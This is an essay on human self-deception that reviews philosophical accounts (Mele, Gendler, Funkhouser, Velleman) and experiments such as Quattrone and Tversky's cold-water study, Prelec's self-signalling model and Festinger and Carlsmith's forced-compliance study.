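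In Mele's account, acting as if p is mostly a result of self-deception, because the person already believes p. But actions can also help produce the belief by steering attention. Mele imagines Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has died. She lingers over photographs of the two of them playing and turns away from memories of him leaving her behind to play ball with her brothers. She does this deliberately, because it comforts her, but she unintentionally comes to hold the false belief that she was the person he loved most.

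Mele cites an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda to show that motives affect belief. She gave 75 women and 86 men an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease linked to cancer. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, heavy and light consumers differed much less. When the reported danger was modest, the women who consumed a lot were no less convinced than the others.

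The experiment doesn't settle what the doubtful women were doing. Lynch (2017), in *An Agentive Non-Intentionalist Theory of Self-Deception*, thinks that people in their position deliberately look for faults in the unwelcome evidence, but without intending to deceive themselves. His account lets us hold self-deceivers responsible for their self-deception, which is harder if their desires merely trigger a mental mechanism. It also explains how they can feel that they are investigating honestly, because honest investigators also look for faults in evidence, though not only in the evidence they dislike.

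Critics of Mele ask why desire biases some beliefs and not others. Don may have wanted to believe that his article was ready just as much as he later wanted to believe that the referees were wrong, yet he revised it for another week before submitting it. Someone who thinks self-deception is intentional can say that Don decided to deceive himself only about the referees. Mele answers that the difference may depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Submitting a bad article would have hurt Don, while wrongly blaming the referees did him little harm. The same idea helps explain the jealous husband, who may fear being made a fool of more than he fears suspecting his wife unjustly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a person may face the same risks and still not deceive himself, so they do not fully explain who does.

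Ellen is a harder case for Mele, because he doesn't think self-deceivers need to believe the truth. He replies that suspicion would be enough, since a student who believes she is doing well, but thinks there is a significant chance that she isn't, has good reason to avoid her teacher. Some psychologists have claimed to show that people do hold both the true belief and the false one. Ruben Gur and Harold Sackeim played recorded voices to people and found that some who denied hearing their own voice still had the skin responses that usually accompany recognising it. Mele objects that a bodily response need not amount to a belief, and that other researchers found similar responses to the voices of acquaintances. He also criticises a well-known cold-water experiment for assuming that people must know at some level what they are doing.

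### Gendler on pretence, and Funkhouser's question

Tamar Szabó Gendler gives a much larger role to acting as if a belief were true. She proposes that in the clearest cases, the self-deceived person pretends that p, often while believing not-p. The pretence does most of what belief normally does, so p feels vividly true and the person acts on it in a wide range of situations. This account avoids both puzzles, because people can pretend things they don't believe and can start pretending whenever they like.

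Doggett, in *Some Questions for Tamar Szabó Gendler*, illustrates this with Alan, an author who tells everyone that his worthless writing is superb and pesters Oxford University Press to publish his collected papers. Alan judges other people's work well and knows the publisher's standards. According to Gendler, he may believe that his work is bad and only imagine that it is good. Doggett then describes Bob, a six-year-old who spends all day pretending to be a troll. Bob talks like a troll and thinks about rotting flesh when he thinks about food. His pretence is as vivid as Alan's and controls as much of his behaviour, but he isn't irrational or self-deceived, so something more must be wrong with Alan.

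In a footnote that Doggett quotes, Gendler suggests that if Alan examined his own mind without inquiring too deeply, he would find the usual signs of believing that his work is good and conclude that he believes it. He would be treating his own behaviour as evidence of what he believes. This inference would be sound for most people, since authors who constantly praise their work usually do think well of it. It fails for Alan because his praise comes from pretence. Bob behaves like a troll all day but doesn't conclude that he believes he is one, because he knows why he is doing it.

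Doggett also observes that self-deception commonly begins as an attempt to deceive others. Alan may first praise his work to win other people over, and the pretence may then spread to the rest of his mind through what Gendler calls contagion. This account is plausible, but it doesn't rule out that Alan ends up simply believing what he first pretended.

Lynch describes PJ Howard, a wealthy man who seems to have believed that his partner, Sharon Collins, was innocent of conspiring to murder him and his two sons. An Irish court sentenced her to six years in prison in 2008, and the evidence included her detailed emails to the man she had hired. Howard insisted that she was innocent, defended her in court and spent a large sum on private investigators to verify her story. Lynch takes a willingness to risk money and reputation on a claim as a mark of real belief. Gendler can reply that pretence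 also drives people to act, but she would then have to explain why Howard's pretence held up when it put his money and reputation at risk. *Is Self-Deception Pretense?* objects to her reasons for rejecting belief as the explanation. Gendler relies on David Velleman's view that belief is directed at truth, and the paper argues that she confuses the state of belief with the process that forms it. If so, a state that someone reached through bias could still be a belief.

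The philosopher Eric Funkhouser concluded that some self-deceived people don't get the belief they want. In his account, a student named Ellen believes that she believes she is doing well in biology, but she doesn't believe she is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that her false belief about her own mind leads her to talk confidently, while her true belief about her grades leads her to hide from the teacher. Acting, or at least talking, as if she were doing well could help sustain the false belief about her own mind.

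Funkhouser's account explains Ellen better than it explains Howard, who paid people to look into the case when he could have avoided the subject. Its critics also doubt that Ellen is self-deceived if she knows the truth about her grades, since she might only be refusing to think about them. Funkhouser later suggested that when what people say conflicts deeply with what they do, there may be no definite fact about what they believe.

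### The woman who acted as a believer

In *No, Really, I've Deceived Myself*, the American writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2009) recounts a conversation with a highly intelligent woman who was nominally an Orthodox Jew. In high school she had thought she was an atheist, but she decided to act as if she believed in God, as Pascal advised. She told him that over time she came to really believe. Yudkowsky thinks she came to believe only that she believed in God.

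Yudkowsky concludes that the woman sincerely but mistakenly believes she has deceived herself into believing in God. She kept saying "I believe in God" and never "There is a God". When asked why she was religious, she described the benefits of believing, not anything God might do. She agreed outright that someone who looked at the universe and wanted only the truth would not even think of God as a hypothesis. Because she expects the benefits of faith, she may still get some of them, as a patient may benefit from a placebo.

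Her choice of words is weak evidence. A reader who commented on the essay noted that atheists often say "I don't believe in God" because it sounds less confrontational than "God does not exist", and believers may speak the same way. A later part of the conversation, described in Yudkowsky's *Belief in Self-Deception*, is stronger evidence. The woman said that she believed people were nicer than they really are. Yudkowsky asked whether people therefore kept surprising her by being less nice than she expected, and she was silent for a long time. If she really expected people to be so nice, they should have disappointed her constantly, but she did not seem to have noticed this.

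But the only record of the conversation comes from someone who was arguing against her, and his conclusion also depends on what belief is. If belief is a set of tendencies, as Alston holds, she had some of them. By Yudkowsky's account she lacked the surprise, at least in her belief about people, but she said yes and celebrated the festivals. A philosopher who equates belief with a disposition to act as though a claim is true might say that her plan had worked.

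Practice can also fail to produce belief. Another reader of *No, Really, I've Deceived Myself*, a Muslim who could not make himself believe, said friends had told him to pray five times a day and read the Qur'an. Whenever he tried, he became more afraid of hell and less convinced that God existed. One person's story can't show how often this happens, but it shows that Pascal's prediction can't be relied on for everyone.

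### When acting on the belief makes it true

The woman's practice had no effect on whether God exists, but the nineteenth-century American philosopher William James was interested in beliefs that can affect their own truth. In *The Sentiment of Rationality* he imagines a climber trapped in the Alps who can escape only by a terrible leap. The climber has never made such a leap and has no evidence that he can. If he is confident, that will steady his feet and he will probably get across. If he has just been reading *The Ethics of Belief*, in which W. K. Clifford condemned believing anything on insufficient evidence, he may hesitate until he is exhausted, jump in despair and fall. James concludes that the climber would be wise to believe what he wants to be true.

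Suppose that climbers who give themselves at least an even chance run at the gap and clear it 90% of the time, while those who are less confident hesitate and clear it only 20% of the time. A climber who puts his chance at 90% is then right, and so is one who puts it at 20%. A climber who is 99% sure is overconfident, because the extra confidence doesn't raise his chance above 90%. And a climber who lands safely has not learned that he would have cleared the gap without that confidence.

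David Velleman thinks ordinary intentions work in a similar way. In *Practical Reflection* (1989), he treats an intention as a belief about what one is going to do. Such a belief tends to come true because people want to know what they are doing, which gives them a motive to do what they expect to do. A woman who decides to go for a walk is not predicting this from her past behaviour. She could have expected to stay at home and been just as right, because then she would have stayed. Velleman calls this her epistemic freedom.

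He uses it to argue that such a belief can be justified before there is evidence for it. The rule that one should have evidence before believing something is meant to keep beliefs true. If a person knows that a prediction about her own action will come true once she makes it, she can make it without that evidence and still avoid a false belief. The do-formula from the two-box game supports this, since it allows her to count what her choice will cause.

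The objection is that she would be counting on evidence she has yet to create. Take a climber who gives himself a chance of 0.2 and knows all the figures. He can see that 0.9 would be accurate if he believed it, but 0.2 is accurate now, and he has observed nothing that supports moving from one to the other. His wish to live is an excellent practical reason to want the higher figure, but it isn't evidence. If he waits for evidence of his own confidence before becoming confident, he will never become confident.

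Readers had much the same argument about Yudkowsky's *Don't Believe You'll Self-Deceive* (2009), which recommends telling yourself that you are incapable of deliberate self-deception, because saying so may make it true. One reader complained that people at risk of fooling themselves were being told to lie to themselves in the hope that the lie would become true, and asked why they should believe it. Yudkowsky acknowledged a chicken-and-egg problem and answered that the method is legitimate only for someone who already has enough potential to know that the belief would come true if they held it. This condition rules out a climber facing a gap that nobody could jump, but it doesn't explain how the climber at 0.2 can get to 0.9.

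Yudkowsky also noticed a resemblance to Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, but could not say whether it was real. By this theorem, a formal system strong enough for arithmetic that can prove "if p is provable, then p" can also prove p. Knowing "if I believe p, then p" does not likewise entitle someone to believe p. If confidence completely determined whether the climber landed, he would know that he will land if he believes he will land, and that he will fall if he believes he will fall. A system that proved the matching statements about provability for both outcomes would have to prove p and not-p, so it would be inconsistent. The climber's knowledge contains no contradiction, but he cannot tell from it which belief to adopt.

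Velleman's argument is more convincing for the walk than for the leap. A healthy person's decision to go for a walk is normally enough to make her go, so she already has good grounds to predict that she will. The climber has similar grounds for believing that he will jump if he decides to. But whether he lands also depends on the width of the gap and the strength of his legs, and he needs evidence about those however he feels.

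Some readers of *Don’t Believe You’ll Self-Deceive* suggested avoiding the disputed belief. A person who doubts her persistence could say that she has the potential to continue through adversity, or that she chooses to act as if she can. Both statements are more likely to be true already. The climber could tell himself that he has a good chance if he commits to the jump, and then run at the gap as a confident man would. James would probably answer that the climber also needs to believe he can make the jump, because only real confidence steadies the feet.

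## Experiments in which people act to get good news about themselves

James's climber could improve his chances by becoming confident, but other actions go along with good fortune without causing it. A 1993 release from the Stanford University News Service cites research linking baldness with heart disease. Male hormones may contribute to both, so treating the baldness would not protect the heart. The philosopher Kent Bach nevertheless suspected that some men who had never minded being bald would now start using a hair treatment.

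A diagnostic action is a sign of a fact but does not cause it. Self-signalling is choosing such an action partly for the good news it seems to give about oneself. Choosing an action for this reason can make it weaker evidence of the fact. For example, a full head of hair may be some evidence of a healthy heart, but it is much weaker evidence in a man who regrew his hair with a treatment.

### Cold water and a healthy heart

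In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies* (1984), Quattrone and Tversky tested whether people would tamper with a sign of their own health. They recruited 38 undergraduates, who thought they were helping with research on the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics", according to PsyBlog's *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023). Each student first held a forearm in circulating cold water until they could no longer bear it.

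The students then heard a false story about their hearts. According to Mijović-Prelec and Prelec (2010), in *Self-deception as self-signalling*, the medical setting made the story believable. The researchers told the students that some people are born with a heart condition that shortens their lives, and showed them charts of typical lifespans with and without it. They also said that exercise reveals the condition by changing a person's tolerance for cold. Some students heard that tolerance rises after exercise in people with healthy hearts, and others heard that it falls. Everyone then pedalled an exercise bike for a minute and put an arm back in the water.

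Most students' tolerance changed in the direction they had heard was healthy. Exercise or having done the test before might change how people react to cold, but either effect would have pushed both groups the same way, and the two groups had heard opposite stories.

Most students also denied trying to change their result. Exploring Your Mind's *Quattrone and Tversky's Experiment on Self-Deception* (2020), a popular account, reports that 29 of the 38 denied it and that 60% of those 29 concluded that they had a healthy heart. According to the Stanford release, the few who admitted trying were less confident in the diagnosis. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe them as pessimistic about their hearts.

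The admitters were right to discount the result. Suppose a student held on for an extra ten seconds because she wanted the good result, and would have done so with either type of heart. In the terms of the two-box game, she intervened on her own test, so the extra seconds are not evidence about her heart. A denier who did the same thing took them as evidence about her body.

Tversky told the colloquium that this denial "is an essential step to making the inference that you are in better health". The results fit his explanation but don't establish it, because nobody assigned students to deny or admit anything. Some deniers may not have tried to change their results, and so had no reason to discount them. The samples were also small. If 60% of 29 deniers drew the hopeful conclusion, sampling error would allow a true share between about 42% and 76%, and the comparison group had only nine students.

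The shift in tolerance alone also does not show that the students were trying to reassure themselves. They may have guessed what the researchers expected and gone along with it. The story may also have changed how the cold felt. A student who hoped to last longer might have found the water less painful, in which case she would have been telling the truth when she said she had made no special effort.

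In their second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky gave each of 315 undergraduates one of two theories about which voters determine the margin of victory in an election. Under the first theory, students could imagine that by voting they would induce other like-minded people to vote. The second gave them no reason to imagine this. Students who read the first theory were more likely to say they would vote, even though a student's own vote had the same causal effect under both.

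This mistake differs slightly from the one in the cold-water experiment. If a student decides to vote for reasons she shares with thousands of others, her decision is some evidence that they will vote too, but it doesn't cause them to. And if she votes only because she has read the theory and wants the good news, her choice is little evidence of what people who have never heard of the theory will do.

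### Whether the deniers knew they were trying

Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of the deniers believed they had not tried to change their tolerance and, without being aware of it, also believed that they had. This conclusion follows a definition of self-deception by Gur and Sackeim, who ran the experiments with recorded voices. They say a self-deceived person must hold two contradictory beliefs at the same time and have a motive for remaining unaware of one of them.

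Mele grants that many students tried to change their tolerance and that most of those who denied it were sincere. He disputes only that the sincere deniers had a hidden belief that they were trying. He argues that a student's wish for a healthy heart, and her belief that holding on longer would be a sign of one, are enough to explain why she did so. He compares her with a woman who enrols in law school because she wants her parents' love and thinks they would love a successful lawyer. The woman may believe that she is there only because she wants to practise law, without believing otherwise at any level.

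To explain why the students sincerely believed they were not trying, Mele borrows a suggestion from Quattrone and Tversky. Most people think they can't control their heart's responses or their pain threshold. A student who wants a good result can keep this in mind while paying less attention to signs of effort, such as how much her arm hurts.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that Mele expects motivation to explain too much. In Mele's example, Sid misreads evidence that Roz has given him and thinks she is playing hard to get. The student in the cold water, by contrast, has to produce the evidence herself by holding on past her natural limit. They argue that whatever makes her do this must register both where that limit is and how far beyond it she has gone.

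The reply separates the cold-water case from ordinary wishful interpretation, but it doesn't prove that the student has a hidden belief. She could put off stopping a few times, for a second or two each time, without estimating when she would otherwise have stopped. Even if some process in her registers the limit, that process need not be a belief, just as a thermostat registers a room's temperature without having a belief about it.

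By 1993 Tversky was describing self-deception in a way that Mele could largely accept. The Stanford University News Service reports that he compared the mind to a company whose accounting department doesn't pass all the essential information to the production department. He thought self-deception was more like this failure than like a direct contradiction between two beliefs.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec give the example of a stroke patient who expressed both beliefs in a single response. He seemed unaware of anything on his left side. When experimenters asked whether a target was present, he hesitated before saying no if there was none. If there was a target on his left, he also said no, but much faster, about as quickly as he detected targets on his right. His speed suggests that he had noticed the target and knew there was no point in searching further, although he said it wasn't there.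 Mele could answer, as he did about skin responses, that detecting something is not the same as believing it is there, but that answer is less convincing here because the patient could control how long he searched. Still, one patient with brain damage is weak evidence about healthy students.

### How self-signalling works

Whether or not the students had a hidden belief, we still need to explain how a person can try to do something without being aware of trying. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec extend a model that Bodner and Prelec introduced in 1995. The model divides a decision between two processes. The first chooses an action, and the second observes the action, infers from it what the person is like, and produces feelings to match. The second process has no direct access to the first, so it has to rely on the action, as an outside observer would.

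The person therefore gets two kinds of benefit from an action. Outcome utility is whatever the action brings directly, such as pain from the cold. Diagnostic utility is the pleasure or distress of what the action seems to reveal. Let x be the action and θ the person's real trait, which she can't observe by looking inward. The model then gives

Total utility of x = u(x, θ) + λ Σ v(θ′) P(θ′ given x)

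Here u(x, θ) is the outcome utility, v(θ′) is how good it would feel to learn that the trait is θ′, and P(θ′ given x) is how probable θ′ seems after the action. The sum is over all possible values of the trait. The weight λ is how much good news counts compared with direct results. Strictly, diagnostic utility is the change from how she felt about herself before, but that earlier feeling is the same for every action, so it doesn't affect the choice.

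To apply the model to the cold-water experiment with invented numbers, suppose a student has heard that greater endurance is a sign of a healthy heart. She initially puts the chance that her heart is healthy at 0.5. Being certain that it is healthy would be worth 10 to her, and being certain that it isn't would be worth 0. The discomfort of ten more seconds in the water would be worth −2. She would put her chance of a healthy heart at 0.7 after a long time in the water and at 0.3 after a short one. With λ = 1, holding on is worth −2 + 7 = 5 and stopping is worth 0 + 3 = 3, so she holds on. If λ were below 0.5, she would stop.

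The model resembles evidential decision theory, under which people should choose the action that would be the best news. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec distinguish the two because in their model a person's real trait also affects her choice, through the outcome utility. For example, a student will stop if ten more seconds would be agony, however much she would like the diagnosis.

The calculation doesn't specify how she arrives at 0.7. Bodner and Prelec considered two rules she might use. Under the face-value rule, she assumes that she did whatever had the best direct outcome for someone with her trait. She thinks that she stopped when the cold became unbearable, and that her time therefore shows what her body can bear. Because she ignores the attraction of good news as a motive, attempts at self-deception always succeed under this rule.

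Under the rational rule, she knows that the prospect of good news affects her choices, and she discounts her actions as evidence. If she would hold on with either kind of heart, she learns nothing from holding on, and her probability of having a good heart stays at 0.5. She will still endure the ten seconds of cold if she thinks that only someone with a bad heart would stop early, because stopping would then reduce that probability to 0. Holding on is worth −2 + 5 = 3, and stopping is worth 0.

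Mijović-Prelec and Prelec use this asymmetry to explain why people make statements they don't believe. They describe a doctoral student who had almost nothing to show for about six years of work. Over sherry with friends, she announced that she would finish her dissertation within the year. When one of them laughed and told her she would never finish, she threw her drink in his face.

If she followed the face-value rule, she had convinced herself that she would finish on time. She took her announcements as evidence in place of progress, since she would hardly have made them if they weren't true. If she followed the rational rule, she gave her announcements little credit, but she would have believed herself at once if she had said she would not finish on time. She therefore had to keep saying that she would finish to avoid saying that she wouldn't, and this left her just uncertain enough to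 be touchy about the subject.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec describe both possibilities by distinguishing the deep belief that drives a person's choices, the belief she states, and the belief she experiences afterwards. She attempts self-deception when her statement differs from her deep belief, and she succeeds to the extent that her experienced belief matches her statement. Funkhouser asks whether self-deceived people get the belief they want, and the answer depends on the rule.

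In a 1985 article quoted in the Stanford release, Tversky and Quattrone described a similar asymmetry in religion. Calvinists think God has already decided who is saved, so good works can only be a sign of salvation, while Catholics think good works help to earn it. They argued that the Calvinist may have the stronger motive to behave well, because a single sin would prove that he was not among the chosen. A Catholic can make up for a sin with good deeds or go to confession.

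The result under the rational rule depends on what a person would conclude from the action she avoids. If the student in the water thought that stopping would tell her nothing either, stopping would be worth 5 and she would take her arm out. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec acknowledge in a note that they leave aside what people should infer from an action that the model predicts nobody would take. In the dissertation example, it is reasonable to assume that the avoided action would be informative, since a student has little reason to say she will fail unless she thinks so.

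They also report unpublished work by Ravi Dhar and Klaus Wertenbroch on shopping that fits the model. Choosing apples over cookies seems to reveal self-control, but choosing between two healthy foods reveals very little. Dhar and Wertenbroch found that people would pay relatively more for a virtuous food when the alternatives included tempting ones, and relatively more for an indulgent food when every option was indulgent, so that choosing it gave them no bad news about themselves.

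### Guessing at Korean characters

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec designed an experiment to resemble the dissertation example, with a distant goal, ambiguous signs of progress, and a real penalty for judging those signs too hopefully. They also ruled out self-fulfilling beliefs by making sure that optimism could not help anyone reach the goal.

In one experiment, 85 Princeton students who could not read Korean characters classified 100 of them as more "male-like" or more "female-like" and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The right answer was whatever most people in an earlier group had chosen, and each right answer earned two cents. Students agreed with one another 60–65% of the time on average, and tended to call characters with circles female. No student learned during the experiment whether an answer was right.

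In the second phase, the same characters came back in a different, random order. Before each one appeared, the students had to predict whether it would look male or female. Because the order was random, they could only guess. They then saw the character and classified it again. Each correct prediction and each correct classification earned two cents.

A student who guessed "male" and then saw a rather female character could admit that the guess was wrong or decide that the character looked male after all. Calling it male would let her feel that she was guessing well. But it would not improve her score for guessing, because the earlier group had already fixed the right answer, and it would make her classification more likely to be wrong.

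The researchers varied how much that feeling was worth by offering one group a $40 bonus for the three students with the most accurate anticipations, and the other group the same bonus for the most accurate classifications. If the model is right, students competing on anticipations should more often distort their classifications to match their anticipations.

Let a be the value to a student of a correct anticipation and c the value of a correct classification, each including its effect on her hopes of the bonus. In Mijović-Prelec and Prelec's extreme case under the rational rule, a student has guessed "male" but privately sees that the character is female. They calculate that she will still call it male if λ is greater than 2c/a. This assumes that she would be equally confident in her classification whichever one she gave, but here saying "male" leaves her at 50–50, while saying "female"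 would make her certain. Allowing for the difference raises the threshold to 2c/(a − c) and requires a to be greater than c. On either calculation, a larger reward for anticipations makes self-deception more likely.

Mijović-Prelec and Prelec sorted the trials by whether the second classification matched the first and whether it matched the guess.

| What the student did in the second phase | Bonus for classification | Bonus for anticipation |
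|---|---|---|
| Kept the first classification, which the guess matched (consistent) | 42.2% | 43.8% |
| Kept the first classification, against the guess (honest) | 27.8% | 24.3% |
| Changed the classification to match the guess (self-deceptive) | 18.3% | 23.4% |
| Changed the classification away from the guess (inconsistent) | 11.7% | 8.6% |

People can change their minds about ambiguous shapes for no particular reason, so a "self-deceptive" trial doesn't prove that anyone deceived themselves. The inconsistent trials provide a baseline for this. If students ignored their random guesses, their changes of mind would match the guess about as often as they went against it, and the self-deceptive and inconsistent shares would be roughly equal. The self-deceptive share was 6.6 percentage points higher than the inconsistent share in the classification group and 14.8 points higher in the anticipation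 group.

In the classification group, students changed their classification on 22% of trials when the guess agreed with it and on 40% when the guess disagreed. In the anticipation group, the figures were 16% and 49%. The guess contained no information about the character, so students should have given this self-generated evidence no weight, but it considerably affected what they said they saw.

The researchers also tested for this influence in each student separately and found that guesses had a statistically significant influence on 53% of students in the classification group and 73% in the anticipation group. Across both groups, guesses influenced 30 students strongly and 20 moderately. The strongly influenced students were the most accurate at first, with 66.2% of their first classifications correct, but their accuracy fell to 62.8% in the second phase. The other students did not become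 less accurate.

On average, students became slightly more confident in a classification than they had been the first time if it confirmed their random guess, and slightly less confident if it contradicted the guess, although agreement with a random guess should have made no difference. The moderately influenced students, who confirmed 63% of their guesses, gained confidence when they did so, but the strongly influenced students, who confirmed 76%, did not. The fitted curve for the increase in confidence peaked at a confirmation rate of about 65%.

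Mijović-Prelec and Prelec think the strongly influenced students had noticed something wrong, since a person might believe she guesses right 60% of the time but would doubt a rate of 75%. If so, these students were closer to the rational rule. They got no reassurance from confirming a guess, but an honest record would have ended their hopes of the bonus. This is plausible, but the researchers inferred awareness from how often students confirmed their guesses and did not measure it directly. The three groups' average confidence ratings also did not differ significantly.

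Another difference between the two bonuses makes the main result harder to interpret. Students competing on anticipations had only two cents at stake in each classification, so they had less reason to classify carefully. Someone who has stopped paying attention may repeat the answer she has just given. The strongly influenced students were especially quick to confirm their guesses. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec take this speed as a sign that they suppressed evidence instead of examining it again, but inattention would also make people fast. These students were highly accurate in the first phase, so they were not careless to begin with, but they may have put less effort into classifying after the bonus changed.

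### Vague feedback and denied effort

Neither experiment told people exactly how much of the result came from their own effort. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer's *Self-deception requires vagueness* proposed that self-deception depends on this uncertainty. In their account, people change a sign through their own actions and then treat it as something they merely observed. Exact information may remove the leeway they need to do this.

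The researchers tested the idea in four experiments with a dot-tracking task. They told people to go as fast as they could, and said that speed was a sign of either above- or below-average intelligence. As in the cold-water experiment, the two stories made opposite results desirable. The researchers also varied whether they gave people vague or precise feedback on their performance. People shifted their speed in the flattering direction only when the feedback was vague.

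The result fits the do-formula. Someone who sees an exact time can compare it with how hard she tried and notice that her effort affected it. If she hears only that she was "fast", she can more easily attribute the result to her intelligence. But the students in the cold water probably had some idea of how long they had lasted, so vagueness about the result can't be the only kind that matters. They may have been vague about why they took their arms out when they did.

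Fernbach, Hagmayer and Sloman (2014), in *Effort denial in self-deception*, focus on this second kind of uncertainty. They propose that people divide their belief between having chosen an action freely and having been caused to do it by something outside their conscious control. Because people are unsure how much each contributed, they can give more weight to whichever explanation is more flattering.

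The arithmetic is the same as for the slip of paper in the two-box game. Suppose that a long time in cold water makes a good diagnosis 80% probable if the person's body alone explains it, but leaves the probability at 50% if she chose to hold on. If she thinks the two explanations are equally likely, her overall probability of a good diagnosis is 65%. If she becomes 90% confident that her body alone explains it, that rises to 77%. She doesn't have to be certain that she didn't try, or to believe two contradictory things. Quattrone and Tversky's deniers could have reached their conclusions this way, which would support Mele on the hidden belief.

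In their first experiment, Fernbach and colleagues told women that pain tolerance was a sign of how good their skin would be in the future. The women changed their tolerance in the favourable direction but rated their effort as if it had changed in the opposite direction. The researchers call this effort denial. They found the same pattern in a second experiment, in which people searched for hidden pictures and believed that their performance revealed their self-control. The first experiment supports Quattrone and Tversky's main finding with a different diagnosis. It also goes further, because the women misreported the direction in which their effort had changed, rather than only denying that they had tried.

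Some newer studies also link self-deception with vagueness. PsyPost's *We cheat ourselves to feel smarter and healthier study finds* describes four studies by the researcher Dommer in which people could cheat to improve their self-image. The first involved 379 undergraduates, ten times as many as the cold-water experiment. They imagined eating certain meals over three days and then saw a list of five calorie options. Dommer gave only one group detailed calorie information, which left the other group more room to choose a flattering number.

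In another study, *The Body Knows What the Mind Does Not* (2026), people who had received uncertain feedback about their performance showed skin responses with some features of deception. The researchers speculate that these people may have told a partial lie, or may have deceived themselves before deceiving anyone else. Mele's objection to Gur and Sackeim could also be raised against the evidence from skin responses.

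### High scores from an answer key

In the cold-water experiment nobody could check a student's conclusion, because the heart condition did not exist. Zoë Chance and colleagues avoided this problem in a 2011 study. They let some people take a test with access to the answer key, which helped them do well. These people then overestimated how they would score on a later test. In one experiment they did so even though the researchers paid them for accurate predictions, which makes it less likely that they were only trying to impress someone.

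Weak students are almost as likely as strong ones to score high when they can see the answers, so a high score should barely change what a person expects of herself. Those who predicted high scores treated the score they got with the answers as though they had earned it without them.

*The slow decay and quick revival of self-deception* (2015) followed such people through four tests, with accurate feedback on their scores after the second and third, and used a questionnaire to measure how prone they were to an inflated view of themselves. Among those who had seen the answers, the half who scored higher on the questionnaire predicted an average of 6.58 on the second test and got 4.84. On the third test they predicted 5.95 and got 4.95. On the fourth, their prediction of 5.74 was no longer significantly higher than their score of 5.11.

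The other half made no significant errors on any of the three tests. People more inclined to manage the impression they make on others did not overpredict more. Both results suggest that a wish to think well of oneself contributed to the error. But the half with inflated predictions had only 19 people, and some of the error may have a simpler explanation. An answer often looks obvious once you have seen it, so people may honestly underestimate how much the key helped them. People with a high opinion of themselves could be especially likely to make that mistake, even with no desire for good news.

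*The influence of different negative feedback on the decay of self-deception* (2025) found the basic result again. People who had seen the answers predicted higher scores on the second test than people who had not, but they did not score higher. Before the third test, some people received accurate bad news about their performance, some received ambiguous bad news, and some received none. Those who received none predicted higher scores than either of the other groups. Even ambiguous bad news therefore lowered people's expectations, although vague feedback had made self-deception easier in the dot-tracking task.

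## Experiments on belief after speaking, choosing or judging

The students who held an arm in cold water wanted a particular result, but people also change their minds after saying or choosing something that brings them no good news about themselves. Psychologists have proposed two explanations. In 1957 the American psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel uncomfortable when two things they know conflict, such as "I find this dull" and "I just said it was fun". He called this cognitive dissonance, and argued that people may change the belief to relieve the discomfort. Daryl Bem, another American psychologist, replied in the 1960s that the change can be explained without discomfort. According to his theory of self-perception, people often have only a faint sense of their own attitudes, and work them out as an onlooker would, from what they did and the circumstances.

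Only Bem's theory describes people as treating their behaviour as evidence. In Festinger's theory, a person changes a belief to feel better and need not infer anything. But the two theories predict many of the same results, so psychologists found it hard to choose between them.

### Telling a stranger that a dull task was fun

The best-known experiment is in Festinger and Carlsmith's *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (1959). They had 71 male students at Stanford University spend an hour on two tedious tasks. Each student spent half an hour putting 12 spools on a tray, emptying it and filling it again, then another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time.

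The experimenter then said that the study compared people who had heard beforehand that the tasks were fun with people who had heard nothing. He told some of the students that the assistant who usually told people this could not come, and offered them either $1 or $20 to take his place. Those who agreed went into the next room and told a young woman, who was secretly working for the researchers, that the tasks were enjoyable. A control group spoke to nobody. Finally, an interviewer who did not know which group each student was in asked him what he really thought of the tasks.

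Festinger and Carlsmith expected the smaller payment to change more minds. They took the amount of dissonance to depend on D / (D + C), where D is everything a person knows that clashes with his statement and C is everything that fits it. A student's boredom belongs to D and his payment to C. Suppose D is 4 and C is 1 for a student paid $1 and 6 for a student paid $20. The ratio is 0.8 for the first student and 0.4 for the second, who can tell himself that he did it for the money.

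| Average rating, from −5 to +5 | Control | $1 | $20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How enjoyable the tasks were | −0.45 | +1.35 | −0.05 |
| Wish to take part in a similar experiment | −0.62 | +1.20 | −0.25 |

The students who received $1 rated the tasks as significantly more enjoyable than either of the other groups did. Ratings of willingness to take part in a similar experiment followed the same pattern, but the differences were not statistically significant. Festinger and Carlsmith also checked whether the $1 students had worked harder at persuading the woman and so persuaded themselves. They had recorded the conversations, and raters who did not know how much each student had been paid scored the $20 students slightly higher on every measure.

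The result is based on 20 students in each group, after Festinger and Carlsmith discarded 11 others, seven of them from the $1 group. Of those seven, two had told the woman that the tasks were boring, and a third had asked for her phone number so he could explain things to her. Students like these may have disliked the tasks more than most. If those three had each rated the tasks −3, including them would have lowered the $1 average from 1.35 to 0.78.

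Bem thought that an onlooker could have predicted these results without knowing anything about discomfort. *Self-Perception* (1967) describes a simulation in which 75 students heard a recording about a man who had done the tasks. A third learned that he had accepted $1 to praise the tasks, and a third that he had accepted $20. The others heard only about the tasks. On average, they guessed that he would rate the tasks at +0.52 after $1, −1.96 after $20 and −1.56 in the control condition. Their guesses were lower than the real ratings but, like them, were much higher for the $1 condition than for the other two.

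Suppose the onlookers think that for $1, 80% of people who enjoyed the tasks would agree to praise them, but only 40% of people who did not. The likelihood ratio is then 2, so the man's agreeing doubles the odds that he enjoyed the tasks. For $20, they may think that nearly anybody would agree, so the ratio is close to 1. If the students judged themselves in the same way, those paid $1 would conclude that they had quite enjoyed the tasks.

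Agreeing for $1 would have been weak evidence that a student enjoyed the tasks, because only one of the 27 students offered $1 refused. If half of the 27 had enjoyed the tasks and all of that half accepted, about 93% of the others must also have accepted, so acceptance would have been only 1.08 times as likely among students who enjoyed the tasks as among those who didn't. An awkward experimenter asking for a favour evidently put more pressure on people than an onlooker would guess. A student who overlooked this pressure could wrongly conclude that he had agreed because he liked the tasks.

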